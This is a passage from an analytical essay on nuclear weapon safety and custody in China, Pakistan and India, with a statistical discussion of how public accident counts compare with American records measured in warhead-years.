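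The evidence for a threat in 1967 is much weaker. Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, reportedly threatened to seize the region's nuclear base at Lop Nur unless Beijing restrained the radicals. The story is no more than plausible, because it reached Western writers second-hand from a closed country in turmoil. Even in the boldest version, Wang only made a threat.

In October 1969 China feared a Soviet attack, and Lin Biao, the defence minister, put the armed forces on alert. Historians generally accept that the alert happened, and they also report that it extended to the missile force and that Lin issued the order before Mao had approved it. The claim about Mao's approval needs more caution, because after Lin died in a plane crash in September 1971, while fleeing after an alleged coup attempt, the party had good reason to portray his earlier orders as unauthorised. If the claim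 is right, central control failed at the top of the chain of command, where a coded lock might not have helped because Lin could perhaps have obtained the codes.

### The bomb that would not drop

Lin's death also influenced the timing of China's best-documented near-accident. Mao wanted a successful bomb drop before the end of 1971 to raise morale in the armed forces. The pilot, Yang Guoxiang, described the flight in 2009 to the aviation writer Bob Bergin, who published the interview as *Recalling the H-Bomb that Almost Backfired*.

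On 30 December 1971 Yang took off in a Q-5 attack aircraft with the bomb slung half inside the fuselage. He was to climb steeply 12 kilometres from the target and release the bomb, which would fly on while he turned away. The bomb did not separate, though he made three approaches and tried all three release mechanisms, until he was running short of fuel. He could have bailed out or crash-landed in the desert, but he decided to bring the bomb back. About 10,000 people at the base went into tunnels. Yang landed with the bomb hanging ten centimetres above the runway.

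The bomb had five safeties. The first came off when the ground crew mounted the bomb, the second 15 minutes after take-off and the third at the target zone. The pilot released the fourth when he decided to drop the bomb, and the fifth was to come off automatically 60 seconds after the bomb left the aircraft. The encyclopedia article *Kuangbiao 1* says at least three were off when Yang landed. His own description suggests four, since he had tried to drop the bomb on every approach. If so, one safety remained, as with the first bomb at Goldsboro. Yang said nobody could be sure whether the bomb would explode if it touched the runway.

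The account is first-hand and detailed, so it is strong evidence for what happened in the air. But Yang was recalling the flight 37 years later, through an interpreter, and he was the hero of the story. He was probably also wrong to call the weapon a hydrogen bomb. According to *Kuangbiao 1*, it was a small atomic bomb intended as the trigger for one, with a yield of 8 to 20 kilotons. A yield in that range would still have been enough to destroy the base.

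Investigators in Beijing found a likely cause in the release mechanism. Because this was the first live drop, staff had taken the unusual precaution of keeping the mechanism warm until they fitted it, and the sudden cold in flight may have jammed it. Sagan had warned that safety measures can cause accidents, and this seems to be a small example. Engineers modified the mechanism, and Yang dropped the bomb successfully on 7 January 1972, so the Chinese did learn from the failure, at least about the faulty part. The base also required anyone near the bomb to wear clothing that would not create static electricity, and it banned metal from the area. Officials kept Yang's name secret until 1999, and nobody abroad could learn from the incident in the meantime.

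### What China asked for and what it got

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for American help with permissive action links, and he took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The treaty was a poor reason to refuse China's request. It forbids giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to make them. China had tested its first bomb in 1964, counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and was asking for a lock. Ding's theory offers a better explanation for the refusal, since an advanced lock involves warhead secrets and the two countries' weapon scientists barely knew each other.

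Contacts grew after 1990. Physics Today's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* describes a tour of Chinese institutes that April by two intelligence specialists from Los Alamos. In June a party of five went to Lop Nur, and three of them worked in intelligence, so the Americans were gathering information too.

In a May 1994 paper for the Department of Energy, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and kept it safe through operating procedures. The warheads were apparently not designed to be one-point safe, and they seemed to lack insensitive high explosive. Hecker and his colleagues inferred this from conversations, since no American had examined a Chinese warhead. If they were right, China still lacked a protection that Britain had tested in 1962.

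Hecker visited the Chinese weapons laboratory at Mianyang, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, in October 1994. His hosts showed particular interest in working together on safety built into the weapons, but their written list of eight possible subjects, which ranged from lasers to neutron scattering, did not include it. Ten years later Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told Hecker that the academy wanted fundamental science most and that only about 100 of its 20,000 staff worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks.

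*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the formal programme to a State Department request of July 1994. Officials limited it to non-proliferation and the control of nuclear material, and the laboratories had much less freedom than they had with Russia. A committee from six government bodies oversaw every contact, because officials worried about spying and about Chinese links to weapon programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker complains that the laboratories lost their close ties to the Chinese weapon designers as a result. He had hoped that work on easier subjects would build enough trust to discuss weapon safety later. The programme never reached that stage, so China received neither permissive action links nor environmental sensing devices from it.

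The main joint event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The civilian side of the relationship had already achieved more. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they went on to build China's system for tracking nuclear material. When Hecker first visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 1994, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He says they have since changed dramatically.

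This is the best evidence in the Chinese case that habits can transfer, and they transferred through people who had spent months working alongside Americans. But Hecker helped build the relationship, so he is not a neutral judge. He is also inconsistent about how far the improvement spread, saying in one place that he is unsure how much the weapons complex adopted and in another crediting the cooperation with better security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The exchange also did not bring independent oversight to the weapons laboratory, which appeared to regulate and inspect itself in 1994.

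China made some progress on weapon safety on its own. Its scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China claimed that its last test, in July 1996, showed that insensitive high explosive worked in its devices. The same series of tests also produced smaller warheads, several of which could fit on one missile. The 1994 paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with weapon locks, but Hecker's later review of Russian sources found cooperation mostly on weapon science and little on safety.

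### The Cox report

In January 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in a classified report that China had stolen design information about the most advanced American warheads. The laboratories came under suspicion and the exchanges stopped.

A separate review for the director of central intelligence, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but concluded that it had probably used them more to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The review advised against giving up scientific contacts, partly because of their value for safety. The Livermore laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* says that elaborate controls had governed the meetings from the start. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objects that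 the Cox report never weighed the losses against the benefits. Both had a stake in the argument, since Livermore had taken part in the exchanges and Panofsky had long promoted contact with China, but the Jeremiah review reached a similar view while accepting that espionage had occurred.

Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapon research, wanted it to say that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but American officials could agree only on "legal". Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) quotes a specialist who still saw more reluctance in Beijing than in Washington. By July 2026 rivalry had derailed official talks on nuclear security, according to the NTI (2026), an American charity that was hosting unofficial talks near Beijing.

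### Low alert in place of locks

For decades China made up for missing hardware by keeping most of its warheads in storage under central control. Central storage guarded against both accidents and disobedient officers, as it had in the Soviet Union. Sagan recommends much the same arrangement in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, urging Washington and Moscow to imitate states with small arsenals and separated components. He also warns that help with weapon safety could backfire if it persuaded a new nuclear state that it could safely keep a large arsenal on high alert. If he is right, refusing China the locks in 1982 may have done less harm than Agnew believed.

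Storage is only a partial substitute, because crews have to move the warheads to the missiles in a crisis, when they are hurried and the leadership may be divided, as it perhaps was in 1969. Storage also doesn't make a weapon safer once it is on an aircraft, as one was in 1971.

China now relies less on keeping warheads off its missiles in peacetime. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapons of China* gives an estimate of 620 warheads in 2026, of which 34 are deployed. That is a small share, but mounting even a few warheads on missiles in peacetime would break with the old practice. The US Defense Department also reports that China has built large new fields of missile silos and is working towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack. This would expose warheads to fuel fires and handling errors, and would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to judge an alarm like the one Petrov faced.

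The danger depends heavily on which warheads China puts on those missiles. Designs tested in the 1990s may have insensitive explosive and perhaps other protections, in which case China had safer warheads before it moved to the higher alert level that requires them. Older designs would be going on alert without the safety that came from storing them apart from the missiles. China does not publish enough about its warheads for outsiders to tell which designs it is using.

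## Pakistan and India, with small arsenals

China, which had to finish its bomb without Soviet help, later became a supplier itself, reportedly giving Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enriched uranium in 1982. By then Pakistan was already building an enrichment plant at Kahuta with European technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. He went home in the mid-1970s with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan secretly bought the parts abroad. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, officials in the Carter administration recognised that export controls could not do enough to disrupt these purchases.

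Pakistan could not learn how to look after a warhead from Urenco, which had never handled one, or from the Chinese blueprint. The blueprint was probably for the type of warhead that China flew over inhabited country in 1966, judging by press reports about a copy that Khan's network sold to Libya and that turned up there in 2004. If so, Pakistan started from an early design by a country whose warheads apparently still lacked one-point safety in 1994. China kept its own weapons safe mainly through central storage and party control. Pakistan could not get either from a blueprint, and its army took charge of the weapons.

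India's first nuclear device, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, so India too had no foreign country to teach it how to store and guard a bomb.

### The army's custody system

Pakistan's civilian leaders at first knew little about the country's nuclear weapons. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) reports that Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto said the army did not consult her before ordering the assembly of the first one, during a crisis over Kashmir in 1990. Naeem Salik, a former official in the nuclear establishment, writes that secrecy discouraged even internal discussion of command, safety and security.

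In February 2000 Pakistan announced a National Command Authority, officially chaired by the prime minister, to make nuclear policy. The political scientists Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver, writing in Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), find that the military-led Strategic Plans Division (SPD) holds real control. In peacetime the SPD keeps warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft. It also seems to store the nuclear cores separately from the detonators, though outsiders do not know how far apart.

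Pakistan says it has its own coded locks. They are probably simple devices that block part of the weapon or its fuse. Arceneaux and Feaver report that someone without the code can bypass them. Technical teams at the bases probably have the skill to do so. The locks would hinder a thief or a lone officer but would not stop the army if its commanders decided to act without the prime minister.

In 2001 neither Pakistan nor India had anything like the American programme of psychological tests, drug checks and mental health monitoring for people who work with nuclear weapons. According to Sagan, that programme had historically removed 2.5 to 5 per cent of previously approved staff each year. Pakistani officials say they have since introduced a similar programme, but the number of people it rejects would be better evidence that it works than their statements.

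The best-known failure involved A. Q. Khan, whom screening of junior staff would not have caught. In 1998 Khan, by then a national hero, claimed that Pakistan had "a flawless command and control system" for its weapons. In 2004 he confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea while he ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory. The government either did not know what he was doing or chose not to stop him.

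Sagan found no independent group in Pakistan that could check the military planners or the scientists. Pakistan set up a nuclear regulator in 2001, but it oversees civilian plants. The Strategic Plans Division has custody of the weapons and, as far as outsiders can tell, also judges its own performance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) noted that American and Pakistani officials continued to express confidence in the controls, but warned that instability in Pakistan could weaken them. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* dismisses some Western fears as bizarre, but accepts theft, sabotage, unauthorised use and collusion between insiders and outsiders as valid concerns.

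### American help after 2001

Before September 2001 the United States refused to help Pakistan make its nuclear weapons safer. Officials in Washington argued that help would reward Pakistan for its 1998 nuclear tests and suggest to other countries that America was not serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after the attacks of 11 September because they now feared that al-Qaeda or its sympathisers might steal a weapon.

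The Bush administration spent about $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, according to a New York Times investigation cited in NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, says the money bought fences, intrusion detectors, surveillance and identification systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The United States also paid for a training centre, which was still unfinished in the year it was due to open, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. An analysis quoted by Pressenza, a news agency, assumes that the Americans also shared advice on screening staff and preventing accidental use.

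Nearly all the programme's known equipment, such as fences and night-vision goggles, protects against theft and would not make a warhead safer in a fire. But the programme roughly followed Sagan's 2001 advice to help Pakistan store and transport its weapons in pieces, and to avoid teaching it how to assemble them safely in case it then kept them assembled.

The Bush administration debated sharing permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan but decided against it. American lawyers saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an obstacle because Pakistan, unlike China in 1982, did not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), quoting the New York Times report, says that some American officials feared sharing the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, while the Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden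 "kill switch".

NBC gave a conflicting report in February 2004, saying that some of the money was helping Pakistan to develop "secret authorization codes", which the Columbia Journalism Review takes to mean PALs. Pakistan denies that it received any PALs. Both accounts could be true if American officials explained the principle of a coded lock and left Pakistan to build one, as Ding's theory would predict for a simple device. But NBC may also have been wrong, or Pakistani engineers may have worked from published descriptions.

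The programme's secrecy makes it hard to judge what the money achieved. The Times held its story for three years at the administration's request. In 2007, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*, people in Washington were debating whether Pakistan's reluctance to reveal details about its arsenal had made the help less effective. Two years later a Pakistani spokesman said that "no talks have ever taken place" with American officials on the arsenal's security. This was at best misleading, because his government had accepted American equipment to help secure the arsenal.

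Pakistan was secretive because its government feared that anyone who knew where the weapons were could seize or destroy them, and that the United States might pass the information to India or use it itself. This secrecy was a serious obstacle to transferring safety culture, because an adviser has to see a storage site to notice lapses such as guards propping the door open. The Americans had something close to that access in Russia, where weapon engineers from both countries compared procedures at Sarov.

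### Civilian custody in India

India's politicians kept nuclear weapons out of the armed forces' custody. At least until the mid-2000s, the civilian Department of Atomic Energy held the nuclear cores, and a separate defence research organisation held the triggers and detonators. India probably also has coded locks of its own design, with the codes under central control. It adopted these controls for domestic political reasons and didn't need a foreign government to teach it how.

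However, the scientists who held the cores had little outside supervision. According to Sagan, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board lost his job after he identified safety problems at power reactors. The director of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which does weapons work, appointed the members of the board that was supposed to monitor the centre. India had copied the form of a regulator but had not given it the power to enforce changes.

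An accident in January 2001 suggested that handling was also lax elsewhere in the defence industry. Yogender Narain, India's top defence official, was visiting a factory in Hyderabad to discuss failures of the Milan, a short-range conventional missile. The missile on display had a live warhead, and nobody had disconnected its electrical circuit. When the plant manager accidentally touched the start button, the missile flew through the programme's quality control officer, killing him, and injured five other people.

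### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022 an Indian air force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It crossed into Pakistan at about 40,000 feet, in airspace that airliners were using, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres from the border. The flight took less than seven minutes. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged some property.

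The Pakistani military announced the crash on 10 March. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened, and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. The two armies have a telephone hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it or any other channel to give immediate warning. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests, and a 2007 agreement deals with accidents involving nuclear weapons, but neither was written for the accidental launch of a conventional cruise missile.

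In August the air force gave a different explanation. Its inquiry found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed all three. By March 2023 one of them had challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In 2024 the air force told the court that the crew had known the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box but had failed to stop the launch. The officer replied that the air force had trained him only for maintenance.

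If the air force's account is right, the mistake was much like the one in Hyderabad 21 years before, when a missile on display still had a live circuit. The two incidents involved different Indian organisations, a state-owned factory and an air force unit, and the lesson seems not to have passed from one to the other. The published findings contain little about why the connectors were attached or whether other crews did the same. India did not take up Pakistan's request for a joint investigation.

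The dismissals fit Sagan's expectation that organisations blame operators, and the officer's complaint about his training supports that reading. But one of the three dismissed was a group captain, a fairly senior rank, and a service that punishes serious rule-breaking is not necessarily hiding a deeper problem. The two-day delay is harder to defend because, whatever caused the launch, somebody in the air force knew within minutes that a missile was heading for a nuclear-armed neighbour.

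Pakistan's forces tracked the missile and did not fire back. Pakistani officers could not have known from radar alone what it carried. The near-accident ended well because they had reasons to doubt that a war was starting, as Petrov did in 1983. There was only one missile, and a ceasefire in Kashmir had largely held for a year.

### Are small arsenals easier to control?

The political scientist Jordan Seng argued in 1997 that new nuclear states have an advantage over the superpowers because they have fewer weapons. An arsenal of a few dozen needs few sites and few people, so leaders can choose the custodians themselves and watch them closely. They can use simple rules and separate storage instead of expensive electronics. A small force is also easier to hide. A government that trusts its hiding places does not have to fire on warning or let field commanders decide when to launch.

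South Africa fits this argument well. It built only six bombs and stored each in two halves in separate vaults. To retrieve them, the president had to order two ministers to pass codes down parallel chains of command. None of this required American or Soviet technology.

Sagan replies that the structure of an arsenal matters more than its size. He concedes that the South Asian forces are smaller and simpler than the superpowers' were, and that storing warheads separately in peacetime makes them safer. But warning times between India and Pakistan are still short. He describes a false alarm in May 1998, just before Pakistan's nuclear tests, when intelligence officers told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. The officers may have misidentified a plane, or invented the threat to make him go ahead with the tests.

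Ten years earlier a conventional ammunition dump had blown up at Ojhri, near Rawalpindi, and some Pakistani decision-makers feared that an Indian attack had begun. A nuclear accident at a base during a crisis could cause the same confusion. Separate storage makes such an accident unlikely in peacetime, but the risk rises once crews start moving and assembling warheads, largely regardless of the arsenal's size.

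Hiding missiles has also proved harder than Seng's argument requires. Pakistan kept its M-11 missiles in special garages at Sargodha, but the roads outside had unusually wide turns for the long vehicles, which gave the site away. Similar roads had revealed Soviet missile silos during the cold war. Christopher Clary, another contributor to Narang and Sagan's book, points out that a state that relies on concealment will want mobile missiles, more storage sites and quick dispersal. These measures make the arsenal harder to destroy, but they also mean more journeys and more places to guard, which can make it harder to control.

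Arceneaux and Feaver offer a better way to test Seng's argument, though this was not their main purpose. Every nuclear state wants its weapons to work whenever ordered and never to go off without an order, but measures that help with one usually hurt the other. Arceneaux and Feaver classify states by when commanders in the field get the physical ability to launch: in peacetime, early in a crisis, or only late in one.

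| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in 2000 | 25–40 | 15–20 |
| Warheads in 2020 | About 150 | About 160 |
| Who controls them | Civilian leaders | The army, through the SPD |
| Peacetime storage | Traditionally in pieces, but some now ready in sealed canisters | At least apart from missiles, probably in pieces |
| Coded locks | Probably, with codes held centrally | Simple locks that base teams can probably bypass |
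| When commanders can launch | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis |

India and Pakistan had arsenals of nearly the same size in 2020 but controlled them very differently. Britain and France also have fairly small arsenals, yet British submarine crews can physically launch even in peacetime, and French crews may be able to as well. A small arsenal therefore makes tight control possible, as Seng says, but does not ensure that a state will choose it.

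Arceneaux and Feaver find that the threat of a conventional invasion explains these choices better than the threat of a nuclear attack. Pakistan, whose army is weaker than India's, wants India to believe that an invasion would quickly lead to nuclear war. North Korea and cold war France faced similar threats and also let commanders have the weapons early. The military's political influence matters too, and no single factor explains every case. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and official statements in countries that keep these arrangements secret, so the classification is provisional.

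None of the smaller nuclear powers has so far had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. This supports Seng's argument in one respect, and Arceneaux and Feaver count it as a point for the optimists. But the conditions his argument depends on are weakening. The Indian and Pakistani arsenals have both grown several times over since 2000. India deployed its first nuclear-armed submarine in 2016, and warheads on a submarine on patrol cannot practically be kept in a civilian vault.

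### Bell and Miller on learning

Waltz and others have argued that nuclear states learn restraint over time, so newcomers are dangerous only at first. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, also in Narang and Sagan's collection, think this is mostly wishful thinking. Governments do not learn as a person does. Nuclear policy is secret, which keeps out critics, and the officers with access tend to prefer offensive plans. It is also often unclear what lesson to draw from an event. For example, people still dispute whether the atomic bombs caused Japan's surrender in 1945.

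Learning from another country is harder still. If the United States urges Pakistan to adopt strict controls, Pakistani officers may reasonably suspect that it wants to make their weapons slower to use and easier to destroy. The United States may also hold back help for fear of making a new nuclear state look legitimate. The American programme after 2001 ran into both problems.

Bell and Miller also show that newcomers take some ideas from the first developer. India's revised doctrine of 2003 allowed a nuclear response to chemical or biological attack, partly because the United States reserved the same option. They quote Salik's observation that Pakistan had "the advantage of hindsight" and plenty of American and NATO writing to draw on, yet its doctrine lagged far behind its weapons. Anyone could read about American mistakes by the late 1990s, so lack of information was not the main problem.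 An institution's leaders still had to be willing to apply the lessons to their own organisation.

The clearest evidence from the two countries is about strategy. After the Kargil war of 1999, which Pakistan started by sending troops across the line dividing Kashmir, each side concluded that taking risks had worked or could work next time. Pakistan lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons, and India began to prepare for limited war and keep some weapons assembled. Neither state moved towards the caution that Waltz expected.

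This is weaker evidence against learning about safety. A state can adopt an aggressive war plan and still handle its warheads carefully, as the United States tried to do. Pakistan's prime minister once hardly knew about the country's arsenal, which now has a formal command authority, code locks and, according to Pakistani officials, staff screening. India and Pakistan also agreed at Lahore in February 1999 to work to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents. Some learning evidently took place, though Pakistan's fear that the United States would seize its weapons and its embarrassment over Khan may have contributed as much as foreign example.

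### Safeguards in a crisis

Pakistan's system is least certain to be safe in the first days of a crisis, when the army plans to abandon its safest practice, keeping warheads disassembled. India might see warheads being moved, take this as preparation for an attack and strike first. The army would also gain control over the weapons just when politicians most needed to slow the crisis down. Indian officials said they detected early steps to ready the weapons during the Kargil war, but Pakistan has not confirmed this.

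In February 2019 India bombed a militant camp near Balakot, the first time a nuclear state had bombed another's undisputed territory. India alerted its nuclear forces and considered firing missiles into Pakistan. It had traditionally been more relaxed than Pakistan about readiness, so this suggests that its late-release system is also under growing pressure.

The test in May 2025 was more severe. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and both countries used missiles and drones over the next four days. On 10 May India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the SPD's headquarters. The Pakistani military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence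 minister then said no meeting had taken place. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

Sagan warned in 2001 that Indian officers were planning conventional attacks on Pakistani air bases, which could damage Pakistan's control over its nuclear weapons and make its commanders fear losing them. India carried out such attacks in 2025, but they did not provoke a desperate response. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported no radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, despite rumours that India had hit a weapons store. This outcome is evidence against the most pessimistic view of Pakistan's custody system.

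The evidence still comes from a four-day conflict in which India did not invade, and Pakistan's weapons are meant mainly to deter an invasion. There is no reliable public account of whether the SPD moved or assembled any warheads. The announcement about the command authority may have been a deliberate warning to India and Washington, or the confusion may have been genuine, and an Indian officer had no way of telling which.

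Pakistan has since strengthened the army further. In August 2025 the government announced a separate rocket force for conventional missiles, which might reduce the country's reliance on nuclear ones. A constitutional amendment in November made the army chief head of all the armed forces and created the post of commander of the nuclear forces. The prime minister must choose this commander from the army, on the army chief's recommendation. A single chain of command may reduce confusion in a crisis, but it also leaves even less room for independent oversight, which no foreign programme had managed to introduce.

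India has drawn a bolder lesson. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that his country would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". He had similarly boasted after Balakot that India had called Pakistan's bluff. A Pakistani officer who saw a single BrahMos missile coming in March 2022 had good reason to think it was a mistake, but he would have less reason now that India has fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani bases.

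## What the accident counts can and cannot show

The Pentagon's official list has 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons, and a British defence secretary counted seven involving British ones. The public record shows fewer accidents for later nuclear states such as China, India and Pakistan. This could mean that these states are safer, that they had fewer chances of an accident, or that they had accidents outsiders never heard about.

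### Three kinds of event

Published lists often mix weapon accidents, false warnings and losses of custody. In a weapon accident, a weapon burns, falls or is damaged. In a false warning, sensors or computers indicate an attack that is not happening. In a loss of custody, the people responsible for a weapon no longer control it or know where it is. These events have different causes, so their totals should not be added together. Weapon accidents depend heavily on how often crews move the weapons, while a false warning need not involve a weapon. A state without warning satellites cannot have the kind of false alarm that Petrov faced.

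Official categories do not match these distinctions. Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the US Navy's code words, in which a "Broken Arrow" could be a fire, contamination, or the theft or loss of a weapon, and a "Bent Spear" was a significant but less serious incident. Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of American nuclear accidents, instead uses "Empty Quiver" for theft or loss. In Drollette (2023), *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, he points out that the Minot error of 2007 was technically not an accident.

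Schlosser estimates that 16 of the 32 official accidents could not have caused a nuclear explosion, and gives the Pentagon some credit for listing them anyway. In one, a bomber carrying two capsules of nuclear material but no bomb vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956. But the Pentagon left out a 1966 case in which a missile warhead fell about eight feet and was dented, because it classed this as a "significant incident".

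Schlosser also found an accident that is missing from the list. In January 1961 a fighter at Lakenheath in England dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engines, and the fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb. He says both governments denied the accident because it happened overseas. The overseas location cannot be the whole explanation, because the list includes a very similar fire at a Pacific base in 1959, with the location withheld.

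The list is an even poorer guide to missile maintenance. The Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at Titan missile sites between 1975 and 1979, according to the Center for Defense Information, but none of them is among the 32 on the list.

### Ten close calls

In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wildeford (2022) found ten incidents that might have led to a nuclear exchange. None occurred after 1995, and he concluded that the danger had fallen. He credits better warning technology, smaller arsenals and calmer politics after the cold war.

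The commenter oeg sorted the ten cases by country. Six were mainly American, three were Soviet or Russian, and one, the Cuban missile crisis, involved both superpowers. No other nuclear state had any. The commenter found this very surprising and suspected that cases were missing, because other countries disclose less than the United States. Even American cases are hard to find. Sagan discovered several through archive work and thought they were probably "just the tip of the iceberg".

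The suspicion is reasonable, but the zero is weak evidence for it. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia built 97 per cent of all nuclear warheads. If close calls were spread evenly over those warheads, the chance that all ten would involve only the two largest powers is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The split between the superpowers is also unsurprising. On the same assumption, we would expect about five of the nine unshared cases to be American, with about a one-in-three chance of six or more. Ten cases are too few to show whether anyone is hiding something.

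The number of warheads is also a crude measure here, because seven of the ten cases began with computer errors. False alarms per year of operating a warning system would be a better measure, but there is little data. *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) found limited public figures for either country on how often possible attacks led to emergency conferences.

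Any such list could also omit a false alarm that ended in all-out nuclear war, because there might be nobody left to record it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Wildeford's estimate that about 5 per cent of such incidents would lead to a nuclear exchange.

### A clean record in a small arsenal

Weapon accidents are easier to adjust for exposure. One warhead kept for one year is a warhead-year. U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the American total for each year up to 1961, and U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives the later ones. From 1950 to 1980, the period of the Pentagon's list, they add up to 596,796 warhead-years. The accident rate was therefore

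32 ÷ 596,796 ≈ 0.000054,

or one accident in about 18,650 warhead-years.

Pakistan had perhaps 15 to 20 warheads in 2000. Kristensen and Norris put the figure at 100 to 120 in 2013, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories in 2017* (2017) at 120 to 130, and Kristensen and Korda at 165 in January 2021. Assuming steady growth between these estimates, Pakistan accumulated about 1,900 warhead-years. At the American rate it should have had

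1,900 × 0.000054 ≈ 0.10 accidents.

If accidents in Pakistan happened independently and at the same constant rate as in the United States, the chance of Pakistan having none would be e⁻⁰·¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. India's exposure was similar, so at that rate the chance of neither country having an accident would be about 82 per cent.

The result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption for Pakistan, 2000–2020 | Expected known accidents | Chance of none |
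|---|---|---|
| American average for 1950–80 | 0.10 | 90% |
| American rate in the 1950s | 1.0 | 36% |
| American rate for 1950–68, up to the end of bomber patrols | 0.21 | 81% |
| American rate for 1969–80, without patrols | 0.006 | 99% |
| American average, but storage cuts the risk by nine-tenths | 0.01 | 99% |
| American average, half of accidents disclosed | 0.05 | 95% |
| Ten times the American average, all disclosed | 1.0 | 36% |
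| Ten times the American average, a tenth disclosed | 0.10 | 90% |

Patrols and alert levels matter because a warhead in a vault has fewer ways to burn or fall than one on a bomber. Kristensen and Norris estimated that in 2013 about 1,800 American and Russian warheads were ready to launch within 5 to 15 minutes of an order, and believed that China, India and Pakistan kept theirs in storage. Nobody has measured how much storage reduces the risk, so the nine-tenths reduction in the table is only an illustration. If the true reduction is close to that, even a fairly careless custodian would probably have a clean record.

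The last row poses the biggest problem for ranking countries. If a state had ten times the American accident rate but disclosed only one accident in ten, its expected public record would be the same as that of a state that had the American rate and disclosed every accident. Even with full disclosure, it would take about 56,000 accident-free warhead-years to be 95 per cent confident that a country's rate was below the American average. Pakistan would need about 340 years to accumulate that many with an arsenal of its 2021 size.

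Measured in warhead-years, the United States once had a longer accident-free run than Pakistan's. The Pentagon's list has no accidents from 1951 through 1955, when the country accumulated about 6,600 warhead-years, but it has fourteen in the next four years. It also has five in 1950, when the stockpile was only 299 weapons, so a constant accident rate per warhead is a rough assumption. A small force that moves its weapons often could be much more dangerous than its size suggests.

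The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction for Britain, whose accident rate may look higher than the American one largely because its definition of an accident is broader. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the British arsenal peaked at about 500 warheads, so it cannot have accumulated more than about 25,000 warhead-years in the fifty years to 2003. Seven accidents would then give a rate at least five times the American one. But the British definition covers suspected damage to a weapon, whereas the Pentagon left out a warhead that was visibly dented.

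### Why careful organisations can look worse

Suppose one air force has 10 mishaps in a year and records 9 of them, while another has 40 and records 4. The safer force has more than twice as many recorded mishaps. If it then records a larger share of its mishaps, its safety will appear to get worse. Britain's official count rose from none to 26 largely because of wider definitions and fuller disclosure.

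The American armed forces kept much fuller records than they published. The secret compilation by the Defense Atomic Support Agency contains about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, according to Schlosser. The Pentagon's published list has only 21 accidents from that period. Many of the entries missing from that list are trivial, but some are serious.

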